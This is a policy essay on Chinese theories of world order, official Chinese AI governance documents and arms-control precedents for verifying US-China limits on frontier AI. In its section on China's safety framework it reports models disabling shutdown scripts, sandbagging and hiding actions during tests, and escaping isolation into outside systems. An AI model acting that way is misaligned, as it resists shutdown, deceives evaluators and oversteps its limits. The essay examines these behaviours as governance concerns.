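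Yuan-kang Wang, also a political scientist, disagrees with Kang and sees coercion rather than consent. His *Harmony and War* (2011) examines the Song and Ming dynasties and finds that their rulers tended to attack when strong and become defensive or conciliatory when weak, much as realists would expect of any state. The historian Peter Perdue thinks the tributary system, in the sense of a single set of rules that Chinese governments applied to all foreigners, is largely a myth. His *China Marches West* (2005) describes how the Qing conquered much of Central Asia and destroyed the Zunghar Mongols in the 1750s.

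Korea's experience supports Wang. When the Ming and the rising Manchus both claimed its loyalty, Korea sided with the Ming. The Manchus invaded and in 1637 forced the Korean king to prostrate himself before their emperor. Korea then sent tribute to the Manchus' Qing dynasty, but many Korean scholars privately kept using the Ming calendar long after the Ming fell. Many of the people who performed the tribute rituals did not accept the authority those rituals expressed. The Manchu invasion falls outside Kang's count because the Manchus did not yet rule China.

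Even if Kang is right, the United States does not share the culture that he says made China's rank acceptable. China's northern frontier may be a closer precedent, and it was not always violent. In 1005 the rulers of Song China and of Liao, an empire to its north, made a treaty. Both called themselves emperor, the highest rank, and they agreed to address each other as brothers. The Song promised yearly payments of silver and silk, and both sides promised not to build new fortifications along the border. The two states kept the peace for more than a century by setting aside which ruler outranked the other and by accepting a limit on arms.

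### The charge of a new hegemony

The political scientist William Callahan argued in 2008 that tianxia could be a new hegemony in which "imperial China's hierarchical governance is updated for the twenty-first century" (quoted in Shih Chih-yu's essay for E-International Relations). Part of his worry is that an order that includes everyone has no room for a people that wants to stay out, so including them may mean converting them.

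In Berlin, Ralph Weber of the University of Basel made the related point that Zhao never says outright that China should be the core of a future tianxia, but that his whole book implies it. Zhao defended his choice of sources and his philosophical method but did not address that point. In a later interview with a Russian journal, *Система «Тянься» для будущего мира и мира в будущем*, Zhao (2024) calls fears of a China-centered system completely unfounded. He says that his version removes hierarchy and one-man rule from the ancient idea and leaves a network without a single center. He also thinks that hegemony has become self-destructive because countries can now do each other so much harm. He adds that tianxia is a philosophy for the future and has no direct bearing on diplomacy.

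This answers the charge as far as Zhao's intentions go, but his design is still a problem. In Berlin he described the Zhou system as a network with a royal domain at its center. According to the philosopher Roger Ames, the Chinese script, along with the classical texts, did the most to draw outsiders into the whirlpool. Zhao grants that the old system would need major changes, but if he removes the center, he needs a new explanation of why states would join. Tang's *All Under Heaven?* (2025) reports that reviewers in two Chinese publications warned that Zhao's history of China risks turning Sinocentrism into a myth. Shih would separate tianxia from China altogether because he thinks both critics and admirers wrongly treat it as national property.

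### What Zhao and Yan have written about AI

Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarizes an essay in which Zhao calls superintelligence an existential risk and proposes several safeguards, including abundant energy, so that people and machines need not compete for it, and a device that destroys an AI system if it tries to modify its own programming. Zhao returned to the subject in a 2022 book. According to Zhou's *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*, he argues there that the danger lies in machines that might become self-conscious, and that only a tianxia system could manage the risks of technology, by using its global authority to limit any high-risk conduct.

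Zhao's diagnosis misses some of the nearer dangers, because a model could help someone make a pathogen without being conscious. He also says in the 2024 interview that a tianxia system will have to wait for AI to develop, along with better energy sources such as nuclear fusion. The world would then need advanced AI to build the authority that is meant to make advanced AI safe. This could work only if AI became useful enough to help build that authority well before it became dangerous.

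Yan has written much less about the subject. His article *Bipolar Rivalry in the Early Digital Age* (2020) treats digital technology mainly as something the United States and China compete over. Applying his theory of leadership to AI safety is therefore an extrapolation that he might not endorse.

### One leader or two

The case that a hierarchical order would make AI safety cooperation easier has four premises:

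1. One state or institution is clearly the leader.
2. The leader restrains itself first, for example by delaying a dangerous model.
3. Others accept its standing to lead.
4. Its restraint spreads, because others copy it or because it rewards those who do and punishes those who don't.

If all four were true, states could follow the leader's example instead of negotiating every limit. But AI has two claimants to leadership.

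The first premise looks doubtful. Yan himself describes a bipolar world. CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026), which the Tsinghua research center published in June, treats the two countries as peers, calling them "two major AI powers" that should work together. The United States is ahead, but a lead of about three months in publicly available models hardly settles which country ranks higher. Zhao avoids the problem by making the leader an institution, though the two countries would have to agree to create it.

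A leading state gives up more by restraining itself when a rival is close behind. A leader three years ahead could pause for six months and still lead comfortably, but one only three months ahead would end up three months behind if its rival kept up its pace. It would lose less ground if Chinese progress depends heavily on American models. Yan would reply that competition for followers gives both powers a reason to behave well. This may be true, but followers are most likely to notice generosity such as free models or training for their officials. Few will admire a laboratory for quietly delaying a model, so rivalry will probably encourage generosity more than self-restraint.

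Smaller states might accept the leadership of either the United States or China, or take help from both. But the cooperation that matters most is between the two, and neither can accept the other's authority without giving up its own claim to lead. *Two Visions of Global Governance in the Age of AI* (Zhang, 2026) describes a growing dispute between them over who should have access to advanced AI and how to govern that access. An American rule that gave models to allies and denied them to China might be good security policy, but in Yan's terms it would be hegemonic. China would have no reason to accept the moral leadership of a state that singled it out.

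The fourth premise fails between the two claimants but might hold for everyone else. Either one could treat the other's pause as an opportunity, and neither can easily punish the other or the states it protects. But if they first agreed on a rule, they could spread it widely. The United States and the Soviet Union worked together on the 1968 treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons, and nearly every state eventually joined. The two powers also exempted themselves from its main prohibition, an exemption that many other states still resent. Judging by the summary in Atalayar's *Morality and bipolarity*, Yan seems to think that international standards, including on arms control, could help steady a bipolar world.

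Hierarchy therefore can't replace a bargain between the United States and China, though it could help extend one to other countries. The idea that stronger states have greater duties is more useful, because it doesn't require either power to accept the other's authority. The stronger side could take a small first step simply because it can more easily bear the risk.

### Who would inspect whom

Classical Chinese texts do describe inspection. The Confucian philosopher Mencius described an ideal system in which the king inspected the lords but no one inspected him. The king toured the lords' states, and the lords came to court to report on their duties. A lord who missed one visit to court lost rank, a lord who missed two lost land, and after a third the king sent his armies.

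Yan's theory implies that a leader, which must obey the rules first, should let outsiders examine its own laboratories before it asks to see anyone else's, at least at first. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, by contrast, obliges states without nuclear weapons to accept inspection, while the five recognized nuclear powers open only the sites they volunteer. A humane authority would also need inspection later, because it can't punish violators fairly without knowing who they are. If its own officials collected the evidence, its rival would reject their findings. Inspection would be most credible if the leader opened its laboratories to inspectors it did not control. That would expose commercial and military secrets, and nothing in Yan's theory would limit that exposure.

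Under tianxia, no government could call inspection foreign interference, because no country would count as foreign. The authority could inspect every frontier AI laboratory, including those in China, and exempting China would contradict the theory. Xiong and colleagues suggest that a tianxia order might strengthen existing international bodies until they could bind even powerful states. This differs greatly from Beijing's defense of sovereignty, which is a good reason not to treat Zhao's theory as official policy in disguise.

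But the authority could enter a data center against the wishes of the United States or China only if it had more force than they do or they had consented in advance. If it depended on consent they could withdraw, it would have the weakness Zhao finds in the United Nations. If it had the force, its inspectors would know every laboratory's secrets and no outside power could check them. Zhao wants his committees of scientists and scholars to be independent of governments and parties. He did not say in Berlin who would choose the members, or what would protect Chinese or American scientists who voted against their own government's position.

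## Sovereign equality and safety in official Chinese documents

The Chinese government starts from sovereign equality, the principle that states have equal legal standing and may not interfere in one another's internal affairs. It does not propose a leading state or an authority above all states. Chinese diplomats were invoking sovereign equality decades before Qin, Yan or Zhao published their theories. In 1954 China and India agreed on the Five Principles of Peaceful Coexistence, which include respect for sovereignty, non-interference and equality, and the Chinese government still cites them.

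Five official texts from 2023 to 2026 apply the principle of sovereign equality to AI or to world order as a whole. None is a treaty, so they show what Beijing wants other governments to hear, but not necessarily what it would sign.

### Anquan and "controllable"

The Chinese word *anquan* covers both "safety" (from accidents) and "security" (from threats), so English translators have to choose. The tenth point of the *Global AI Governance Action Plan* (2025), the official English text from the Chinese Consulate General in Düsseldorf, is about the governance of AI safety. In *China's Action Plan for Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), another translation of the text that the state news agency Xinhua carried, the same point is about security governance. The translations also differ on whether a platform for states to recognize each other's assessments would cover "safety"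 or "security" assessments.

*Anquan* covers more than either English translation suggests. In September, China's main standards body for cybersecurity and AI, TC260, published its *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026). Among the *anquan* risks inherent in AI, it lists the possibility that certain countries will use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. Few American engineers would call an export control a safety risk. If the two governments agreed to report "AI safety incidents" without defining the term in both languages, each could in good faith expect a different set of reports.

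"Controllable" (*kekong*) is just as flexible. In DigiChina's *Forum* on the 2026 World AI Conference, Rebecca Arcesati of the Mercator Institute for China Studies points out that it can refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. It can also mean what AI safety researchers would expect, that people can correct or stop the system. An official who praises "safe and controllable AI" might mean a model that accepts shutdown, a chatbot that avoids forbidden topics, or a data center that runs on Chinese chips.

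### What the five texts ask for

Xi Jinping announced the *Global AI Governance Initiative* (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2023) at a Belt and Road forum in October 2023. The initiative asks states to respect the sovereignty and laws of any country to which they supply AI, and not to use AI to interfere in its politics. It says that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, whatever their size or social system, and opposes exclusive groups that hold other countries back. It offers shared knowledge, open-source technology and help for developing countries, and supports discussions within the United Nations on an international institution to govern AI.

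The ministry wants developers to build systems that people can review, monitor and trace, but does not say who should review them. It also wants governments to decide by consensus, which in practice lets any one of them block an inspection scheme it dislikes.

The Chinese original, unlike the English version, states that anyone who provides AI to another country should accept the jurisdiction of that country's law. Brazil could then examine a Chinese or American model for dangers before allowing its sale in Brazil, and neither Beijing nor Washington could object that this infringed its sovereignty. But the same principle gives Brazil no right to send inspectors to a laboratory in Hangzhou or San Francisco, so it does very little about dangerous training runs.

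The Action Plan of July 2025 is more practical. Most of its 13 points concern development, including data, energy, computing infrastructure and open-source communities. The point on safety calls for states to build systems for testing AI, share information about threats and prepare emergency responses. The platform for recognizing each other's assessments appears under a different point, on helping developing countries build their capacity. It is the closest any of the five texts comes to joint testing, but mutual recognition means that one state accepts another's results without repeating the test. This saves work for states that trust each other, but it would remove a check that rivals probably want.

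The third text is about world order in general. Xi proposed the Global Governance Initiative in September 2025. The foreign ministry's *Concept Paper on the Global Governance Initiative* (2025), published the same day, praises the UN-centered system built after 1945. According to China Policy's *GGI concept paper released*, the initiative rests on five ideas: states should treat one another as sovereign equals, obey international law, work multilaterally, put people first and produce practical results. Checking whether states keep their promises is not among the five.

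*More Just and Equitable Global Governance*, a white paper that China's State Council Information Office published in June 2026, expands on these ideas. It calls sovereign equality the supreme norm in relations between states and complains that international bodies often make decisions that nobody carries out. It calls for "rigorously enforcing the international rule of law", by which it means applying the law equally to everyone, with large countries setting an example, but it names no body to enforce it. On AI, it asks states to guard a "red line of security and ethics" but doesn't define the line.

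Outside readers disagree about how ambitious the white paper is. The Jamestown Foundation, an American research institute, sees a plan to displace the West by leading the developing countries of the Global South. Chatham House's *China sets out its vision for a new global order* (2026) describes global ambitions held back by financial restraint. The white paper says that the existing system needs reform but not replacement. A government that wanted to overturn the system might well say the same, but China has good reason to mean it, since it has a permanent seat and a veto on the UN Security Council.

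Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026, *Joining Hands to Build a Just and Equitable System* (Xi 2026), is the most authoritative of the five. Xi asks states to adopt laws, technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response so that AI always stays under human control. He doesn't say whether states would run these systems separately or share them. He offers training places and other aid to developing countries and welcomes the founding of WAICO. He wants a global framework based on consensus "at an early date", but doesn't mention inspection.

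Governments rarely mention inspectors in statements of principle, so this omission does not imply that China refuses inspection. China accepts foreign inspectors under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and it covers its record on such treaties in a separate white paper on arms control. Sovereign equality in the Chinese sense permits inspection of a state that has consented to it. It would be much harder to reconcile with surprise visits that the host cannot refuse, or with rules that apply to some states and exempt others.

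### True multilateralism and other countries' security

Xi asked states to practice "true multilateralism", a phrase meant to exclude coalitions that Beijing thinks serve one country or bloc, such as the group of American allies that restricts sales of chipmaking equipment to China. In the white paper, the essence of multilateralism is wide consultation and joint decisions by all countries, with the United Nations at the center.

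A strict reading of true multilateralism makes an agreement between only the United States and China rather awkward. The white paper objects to governance by a select few and warns against relations between states becoming "a game among powers". Yet a limit on frontier AI would have to begin with those two powers, and waiting for consensus among 193 UN members could take many years. In practice, China has been more flexible. In November 2024 Xi agreed with President Biden that AI should not control nuclear weapons, and the two leaders did not go through the United Nations first. Beijing will probably accept a bilateral deal it wants despite the principle, though it could cite the principle to refuse an unwelcome one.

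In the same speech Xi opposed "overstretching the national security concept" in AI and placing one country's security above that of others. The complaint about overstretching is aimed mainly at American export controls, which Washington justifies on national security grounds. China had already made this complaint in its submission to the United Nations on the Global Digital Compact, an agreement on digital cooperation. Xi's objection to placing one country's security above that of others rests on the idea of common security, that no state can stay safe for long by making others less safe. This idea resembles Zhao's principle of relational rationality, which also puts minimizing mutual harm first.

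The principle is also convenient for the country with fewer chips. A better test of it is whether Beijing applies it when China has something to withhold. Arcesati mentions media reports that China may restrict foreign access to its open-source models, and says it is unclear whether the motive is concern about misaligned AI or about leaking know-how. Restrictions meant to protect Chinese know-how would look much like what Xi opposed. Chinese officials also see foreign models as threats. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that in September 2026 the minister of state security, Chen Yixin, warned that Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber could endanger China's critical infrastructure. American officials have similar fears about Chinese models.

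Under common security, neither side's security comes first, so neither side can demand verification access that it would refuse to give. This implication appears in none of the five texts. American negotiators could accept this principle more easily than some others, because their agreements with Moscow also had reciprocal inspections.

### How far officials sound like the scholars

The official documents most closely match Zhao's ideas. Chinese leaders speak of a "community with a shared future", and China Daily quoted a foreign ministry spokesperson who presented the 2023 AI initiative as part of that vision. The 2026 white paper compares the world to one giant ship rather than some 190 small boats, an image that would suit Zhao's world without outsiders. An earlier white paper from China's State Council Information Office, *A Global Community of Shared Future* (2023), has a chapter on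 the roots of the shared future idea in Chinese history and culture.

Ren Xiao's theory of symbiosis also has an official counterpart. Xi told his Shanghai audience that AI should not erode the diversity of civilizations, and that people should appreciate and share the beauty of each. He was probably echoing a maxim by the sociologist Fei Xiaotong. The maxim ends by looking forward to great harmony in *tianxia*, a line that the English text of Xi's speech does not include. The diversity that officials endorse seems to be diversity between countries rather than within them. DigiChina's Johanna Costigan finds it hard to imagine Beijing supporting Taiwan's project to build a language model on its own government's data, its Indigenous languages and traditional Chinese characters.

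In the white paper, the Chinese government asks major countries to lead by example in following rules. Yan Xuetong asks for something similar, but he would also let the leading state reward and punish others. The government, by contrast, gives major countries extra duties but, at least officially, no extra authority.

Where the theories conflict with sovereignty, the government's texts uphold sovereignty. Zhao considers the United Nations too weak, while the white paper says the organization's leading position should be "rock solid". In Qin's theory, norms depend on relationships, but sovereign equality gives states the same legal standing however close their relations are. So the theories do not appear to have determined the government's position on sovereignty, the point that matters most for inspection. The vocabulary they share with the government's texts is weak evidence of influence,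 since officials and scholars draw on the same classical tradition.

### Loss of control in three safety frameworks

The government's international texts contain little about how AI could escape human control. The AI Safety Governance Framework, a domestic series that TC260 writes under the guidance of the Cyberspace Administration, covers this in detail. The frameworks are not legally binding, but TC260 also writes the standards that Chinese developers have to meet.

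Version 1.0 came out on 9 September 2024. TC260 wrote it to implement the 2023 initiative, according to the introduction in *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024), published by SESEC, a European project that monitors Chinese standards. TC260 treated loss of control as a future risk and could not rule out that AI might one day acquire resources by itself, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

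Version 2.0 followed a year later. The Straits Times reports that it described an AI making a sudden leap in intelligence, then beginning to acquire resources and seek power. The new version also made "preventing loss of control" a principle of governance, which an expert commentary on the Cyberspace Administration's website said concerned threats to human survival. SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0* notes that this version also introduced principles for grading risks. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, two American analysts, Sheehan and Singer (2025), saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models, alongside the Communist Party's unwavering focus on information content.

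Version 3.0 of the framework appeared at the opening of China's Cybersecurity Week in Jinan on 14 September 2026 (China Daily, *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary*, 2026). In it, TC260 describes incidents that had already happened, citing industry reports of models that changed or disabled a shutdown script to keep working, and of models that recognized a test and deliberately did worse on it or hid what they had done. In other reported cases, models broke out of their isolation and entered real outside systems to improve their scores. The framework names no companies, but this last description fits the OpenAI agents that broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face in July.

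TC260 also warns that AI shows signs of recursive self-improvement, and asks whether humans will be able to foresee and control how fast and in what direction it develops. It calls for research on common norms for catastrophic risks and wants WAICO to help coordinate international work.

It also criticizes closed models for having opaque safety mechanisms that outsiders can hardly audit, which bears directly on verification. It is franker than one might expect about open models, the Chinese specialty, and acknowledges that users can strip out their safeguards and that developers can't repair every copy. An inspection scheme would have to deal with both problems, though American companies would be more uncomfortable with scrutiny of closed models.

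Rules for AI agents, which carry out tasks with little supervision, are more specific. In May 2026 the Cyberspace Administration and other bodies issued guidelines that require developers to get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behavior by agents. Under the guidelines, users should keep the final say over an agent's decisions. The Straits Times points out that Chinese standards allow developers to hire outside assessors, but Beijing has not proposed the independent monitors inside AI companies that Anthropic has called for.

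### What Xi meant by loss of control

Toward the end of his Shanghai speech, Xi asked for measures to "forestall loss of control". Arcesati calls this Xi's first known reference to loss of control specifically in AI, though in January Xi had raised the danger in a Politburo discussion of future technologies.

She thinks he probably meant AI systems going wrong, but she doubts that China's leaders worry about alignment in the way that AI safety researchers abroad do. An essay published in the party's leading theoretical journal the day before the speech treated human control more broadly, as preserving human judgment and power in an age of AI. That could cover anything from workers depending too heavily on chatbots to the party's hold on society. Arcesati notes, however, that Xi distinguished "inherent" from "secondary" risks, and that "inherent" might refer to flaws in the models themselves.

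TC260 clearly drew on Xi's speech when it wrote Framework 3.0. The preface refers to his four questions about AI and reuses several of his phrases. The principle of preventing loss of control, which begins with agents whose behavior has escaped control, repeats almost word for word his sentence on laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. The framework also uses his two categories of risk, inherent and secondary. Inherent risks include models that deceive their testers and refuse commands. Secondary risks include effects on social structure and ethics, as well as AI that escapes human control.

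The regulators who carry out Xi's instructions therefore read them as covering misaligned AI, along with much else. This doesn't prove that Xi had misalignment in mind, because officials often interpret a leader's general phrase to suit the work they already want to do. Technical specialists may still have influenced the leadership, since "preventing loss of control" was a principle in TC260's framework ten months before Xi used the phrase about AI in public. But the timing would be the same if the leadership had asked for the framework.

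Xiaomeng Lu of the consultancy Eurasia Group, also writing for DigiChina, offers a less flattering explanation. Chinese officials treated the safety of the underlying models as a distant problem while those models lagged. Now that they are near the frontier, China needs to show it takes other countries' concerns seriously if it wants to lead. Lu leaves open whether the change is strategic or opportunistic.

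The language has since become stronger. In mid-November 2026, the party journal *Qiushi* warned that in an "intelligence explosion" AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. jacquesthibs (2026), in *Trump on superintelligence*, reports that Sheehan considers this the strongest statement on existential risk in a Chinese outlet this authoritative. jacquesthibs adds that some readers may take it as the journal's own view, and that the article does not call for slowing down.

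### Forty-four documents compared

In *Promising Topics for U.S.-China Dialogues on AI Risks and Governance*, Siddiqui, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) make a more systematic comparison than individually selected phrases allow. They collected 30 Chinese and 14 American documents in April 2024, including government policies, company white papers and papers that accompanied new models. They left out international declarations because they wanted to know what each side says to its own people.

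Researchers read the documents line by line in the original languages and labeled 430 passages, 241 of them Chinese, by the risk or governance method they discussed, using a classification adapted from Georgetown University. Two researchers then separately judged how far the two countries agreed on each topic. They rated overlap "strong" if most or all of the material agreed, "moderate" if there were also key differences, and "weak" if most of the evidence pointed to different understandings or emphases.

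| Overlap | Risks | Methods of governance |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | Too little information for users; unreliable systems | Using AI to improve safety; consulting companies, experts and the public |
| Moderate | Lack of robustness; bias; systems nobody can explain; dangerous capabilities; weak cybersecurity | External audits; licensing or registration; watermarks; model evaluations; adversarial testing |
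| Weak | Privacy | Risk assessments; disclosure; controls on data and computing power; liability; pilot schemes |

The two countries agree more about the risks of AI than about how to address them. They agree little on disclosure or on controls over computing power, which are among the measures an arms-control-style agreement would need most.

The moderate category hides some large differences. Both countries favor testing for dangerous chemistry, for instance, but a Chinese government think tank put hazardous chemicals under "content security", in the same group as gambling and pornography, while the American documents focus on how much a model would add to someone's ability to build a weapon. The American documents also treated outside audits as desirable, whereas the Chinese ones made them an option for companies that couldn't do the work themselves. The Straits Times' account of Chinese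 standards two years later is broadly similar.

The study's evidence from both countries quickly became dated. The American evidence relies heavily on Biden's executive order on AI, which President Trump has since rescinded. The Chinese documents predate all three versions of the safety framework, so the finding that self-replication and evasion of control were much more widely discussed in the United States is now weak evidence of Beijing's position. The researchers did not formally measure how consistently they coded the passages. Siddiqui and colleagues also acknowledge that the topics on which two governments agree are not necessarily the ones most worth discussing.

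### Is Chinese policy converging with Western concerns?

Some Western observers think the two countries increasingly fear the same things. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in 2025 that China cares about the same safety risks as "us". MIRI's *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects statements to this effect. China's UN ambassador said in 2023 that humanity must be able to "press the stop button". Vice Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a gray rhino, an obvious danger that people ignore.

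The memo's quotations are useful, but MIRI, an American institute that campaigns for an international halt to superintelligence development, chose them to show that China is willing to cooperate. The memo quotes Xi on keeping AI under human control but leaves out his next sentence, in which he attacks the overstretching of national security.

In December 2024, 17 Chinese developers signed safety commitments that closely resemble the ones companies from several countries made at a summit in Seoul. Scott Singer saw this as a surprising consensus between the two countries' developers. The Shanghai AI Laboratory has used British government software to test models for dangers such as strategic deception. But *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, a 2025 article in AI Frontiers, found that none of the Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments had fulfilled them, and that DeepSeek was missing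 from a second round of the Chinese commitments. It concluded that Chinese policy puts development and growth ahead of frontier safety.

Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and official language, rejects the idea of convergence. He examined the standards for generative AI that the Cyberspace Administration released in March 2025. Developers must guard against 31 risks, the first of which is violations of "core socialist values", and must keep a bank of at least 2,000 test questions that they update every month. A body central to drafting the standards helped write a set of sample questions that treat advocacy of human rights as a possible threat to state power. Ten of the 17 companies that signed the December commitments contributed to the standards.

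Colville also questioned three Chinese chatbots. When he asked for exchange programs on Uyghur cultural preservation, the models from Zhipu and DeepSeek named none and praised the government's efforts to preserve minority cultures. Alibaba's model suggested some and added material about the government's own work. He thinks the Chinese state's idea of safe AI is unsafe by the standards of freer societies, because it helps an authoritarian government shape what people believe.

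Colville is right that political control comes first in the rules that Chinese chatbots must satisfy before release. But his article predates versions 2.0 and 3.0 of the framework, in which regulators added misaligned AI to their list of dangers and kept everything already on it. This makes it hard to argue that Chinese regulators care only about political content.

A Chinese company still can't legally offer a chatbot to the public without passing the tests on political content, while most of what TC260 has written about deceptive or self-improving models is advice. Lu describes China's requirements for foundation models as modest. Kendra Schaefer of the research firm Trivium China expects more testing before release and stricter limits on what developers may publish. The case for convergence would be much stronger if regulators held back a commercially important Chinese model because it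 resisted shutdown or deceived its testers.

American and Chinese officials could agree on a test of whether a model resists shutdown without agreeing on what it may say about Taiwan. Recognizing each other's full *anquan* assessments would be much harder, because American regulators would be accepting a certificate that also covers a model's adherence to core socialist values.

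## What arms control agreements assume and how China has treated them

Accepting another country's test results takes some trust, but a limit on frontier AI would take either much more trust or a way for each government to check on the other. Most Western ideas about how rivals can check on each other come from Cold War nuclear agreements that were made without China. China has since signed or ratified more than 20 arms control treaties and let in hundreds of inspection teams, but it has never accepted a numerical limit on its nuclear weapons.

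### The Western model

The economist Thomas Schelling gave an early account of the model in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization* (2005), an essay first published in 1960. He argued that enemies could cooperate to make war less likely while keeping the weapons that deterred each of them from attacking. A good agreement might even call for more weapons, if they made a surprise attack less tempting. Most people at the time thought of arms control as disarmament, a series of steps toward a world without weapons. Schelling and Morton Halperin developed his argument in *Strategy and Arms Control* (1961). Their work and the treaties that Washington and Moscow later signed rest on roughly five premises.

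1. Rivals share an interest in avoiding disaster. Neither superpower wanted a war that began with a false alarm.
2. Either side may cheat. Schelling thought the common interest did not depend on trust, and that pretending to trust each other could make agreement harder.
3. The parties can count what they limit. New START, the American-Russian treaty that expired in February 2026, allowed each side 1,550 deployed strategic warheads.
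4. Checking deters cheating, because a cheat who expects discovery also expects to lose the other side's restraint.
5. Duties are roughly symmetrical. Under the 1987 missile treaty the Soviet Union destroyed more than twice as many missiles as the United States, but both ended with none.

Soviet conduct suggests that checking compliance matters. In 1983 American satellites detected a large radar near Krasnoyarsk that violated the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, and the Soviet government eventually admitted the violation. The Biological Weapons Convention, also from 1972, had no inspectors, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret germ weapons program while it was a party to the convention.

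How much inspection an agreement needs depends on what each side gains from it. The invented freeze described earlier is worth 4 to State A and 2 to State B. A state that cheats undetected gets 6, but if the other side detects the cheating, both return to racing and get 1. If the probability of detection is p, cheating is worth 6(1 − p) + p, or 6 − 5p, on average. A will keep the deal if p is above 0.4, but B will keep it only if p is above 0.8. The state that gains less therefore needs closer inspection. If it is also the weaker state, it has more to fear from what inspectors might learn.

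Western governments have also made agreements with little or no checking. Schelling's example was a pause in nuclear testing with no written agreement and no inspectors. He counted it as arms control because each side probably expected the other to resume testing if it did. The Soviet Union resumed in 1961. In 1991 Presidents George H. W. Bush and Mikhail Gorbachev each said he would withdraw thousands of short-range nuclear weapons, again without inspectors. Washington and Moscow also had confidence-building measures, including a hotline from 1963 and a 1988 agreement to notify each other of missile launches. An American negotiator who rejected every AI pledge that lacked inspectors would be stricter than Washington often was with Moscow.

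Schelling also saw that an agreement could become outdated while diplomats were still drafting it. Between two conferences on a test ban, researchers worked out how to muffle an underground explosion, which made the ban look much harder to police. A limit on AI training would probably become outdated faster, since developers keep finding ways to get more out of the same chips.

### Nuclear thinking in China

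Schelling's premises suited two superpowers that each feared a surprise attack. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, argues in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that China's problem was instead coercion by stronger states. Wu traces China's 1955 decision to build the bomb to American nuclear threats during the Korean War. More threats followed, from the United States over Taiwan and from the Soviet Union in 1969.

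Beijing saw arms control as another form of pressure. In 1963, before China had tested a bomb, Britain, the Soviet Union and the United States tried to bring it into a partial test ban. Rust (2025) recalls in *Could China's New Nuclear Weapons Signal a New Era of Arms Control?* that China's government called the treaty a "big fraud". By Wu's count, the United States had carried out 1,050 tests and China 45 by the time a full ban was ready to sign in 1996. Wu thinks Chinese officials learned from this history to prioritize building a retaliatory force and keeping it secret over reassuring others.

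In *Understanding Chinese Nuclear Thinking* (2016), Li Bin, a physicist and arms control expert at Tsinghua, and Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment found that American and Chinese experts use different terms and contrasting ideas of security. In Li's account, American analysts look for hostile states and assess the threat from each, while Chinese analysts worry more about weaknesses in their own country, especially technological backwardness, that would let any state push it around. If Chinese officials think about AI in this way, a freeze that left China behind would preserve the danger that worries them most.

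Three features of Chinese nuclear policy differ from the Western model. The first is the promise never to use nuclear weapons first, which China made on the day of its first test in 1964. China repeats the promise in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), a white paper from the State Council Information Office.

Strength in conventional forces seems to explain a promise not to use nuclear weapons first better than either the size of the arsenal or an idea of order. A country with a small arsenal gives up little by making the promise, because a small force can't disarm a large one by striking first. But Pakistan and North Korea both have smaller arsenals than China and keep the option of striking first. Pakistan has always kept it, while North Korea promised in 2006 never to use nuclear weapons first but passed a law in 2022 that allows it to do so.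 The Soviet Union made the promise in 1982, when it had thousands of warheads and a powerful army, and Russia dropped it in 1993, when its army was in poor shape. Still, China has kept the promise while its stockpile grew from about 260 warheads in 2015 to 600 in 2025, by the estimates Wu cites. This is mild evidence that China believes in it, though no outsider can verify a promise about what a government would do in a war.

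China also prefers openness about intentions to openness about numbers. According to the 2025 white paper, transparency about intentions and policies has the most practical significance at present, and the no-first-use promise is the most practical form of transparency. The government gives no warhead count. Qin Yaqing's relational theory would predict this preference, since in that theory a state must know its relationship to another before it can judge the other's actions.

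A simpler reason for China's secrecy is that a first strike on a small arsenal could leave it too few missiles to retaliate. If an enemy that knew where a country kept its missiles could destroy 95% of them, a country with 2,000 would have 100 left, while a country with 20, roughly what China had in range of the American mainland around 2000, would have one. Other small nuclear powers keep secrets too. Britain stopped publishing the size of its operational stockpile in 2021, and Israel has never confirmed that it has nuclear weapons.

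If China is secretive about its arsenal because it is weak, it should become more open as its missiles become harder to destroy. It has built some 320 new silos and still publishes no figures on its arsenal, but Wu says Chinese strategists continue to worry about American missile defenses and precision weapons. He wants Beijing to learn from the Cold War that reassuring a rival can serve a country's own interests, and wants Washington to help by accepting that each country is vulnerable to the other. Tong Zhao is less sure that technical reassurance would be enough. He argued in 2024 that China's leaders were expanding the arsenal largely because they believed a larger one would make Washington accept China's rise.

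Finally, China wants the countries with the largest arsenals to cut first. It assigns them "special and primary responsibilities" and says that others should join the negotiations when conditions are ripe. This resembles Yan Xuetong's demand that the leading state obey first, but it also exempts China from cutting first. Climate policy is a fair test of whether China applies the same principle when it is the largest. China has been the largest annual emitter of carbon dioxide since the mid-2000s, yet it still argues that rich countries should do more because they have polluted for longer. That argument has merit, but it bases duties on past emissions rather than present size.

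Beijing could easily apply its nuclear argument to AI. The American stockpile of about 3,700 warheads is about six times the size of China's, and the United States has about five times as much AI computing power as China.

### Inspectors on Chinese soil

The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best evidence that China can accept intrusive inspection. China ratified the treaty in 1997 and had received 701 inspections by the end of 2024, according to the State Council Information Office. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial plants. No other member has declared as many industrial sites or received as many inspections, so China does carry the larger burden under this treaty, although it does so because the treaty's rules require it.

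Several things made this easier for China to accept. The inspectors work for an international organization, the same rules apply to every member, and the host can cover equipment unrelated to the convention. China also benefits because the convention obliges Japan to pay for destroying the chemical weapons its army abandoned in China during the Second World War. The most intrusive procedure, which lets any member demand a short-notice "challenge" inspection of a suspicious site in another member's territory, has never been used. American law lets the president refuse such an inspection on national security grounds.

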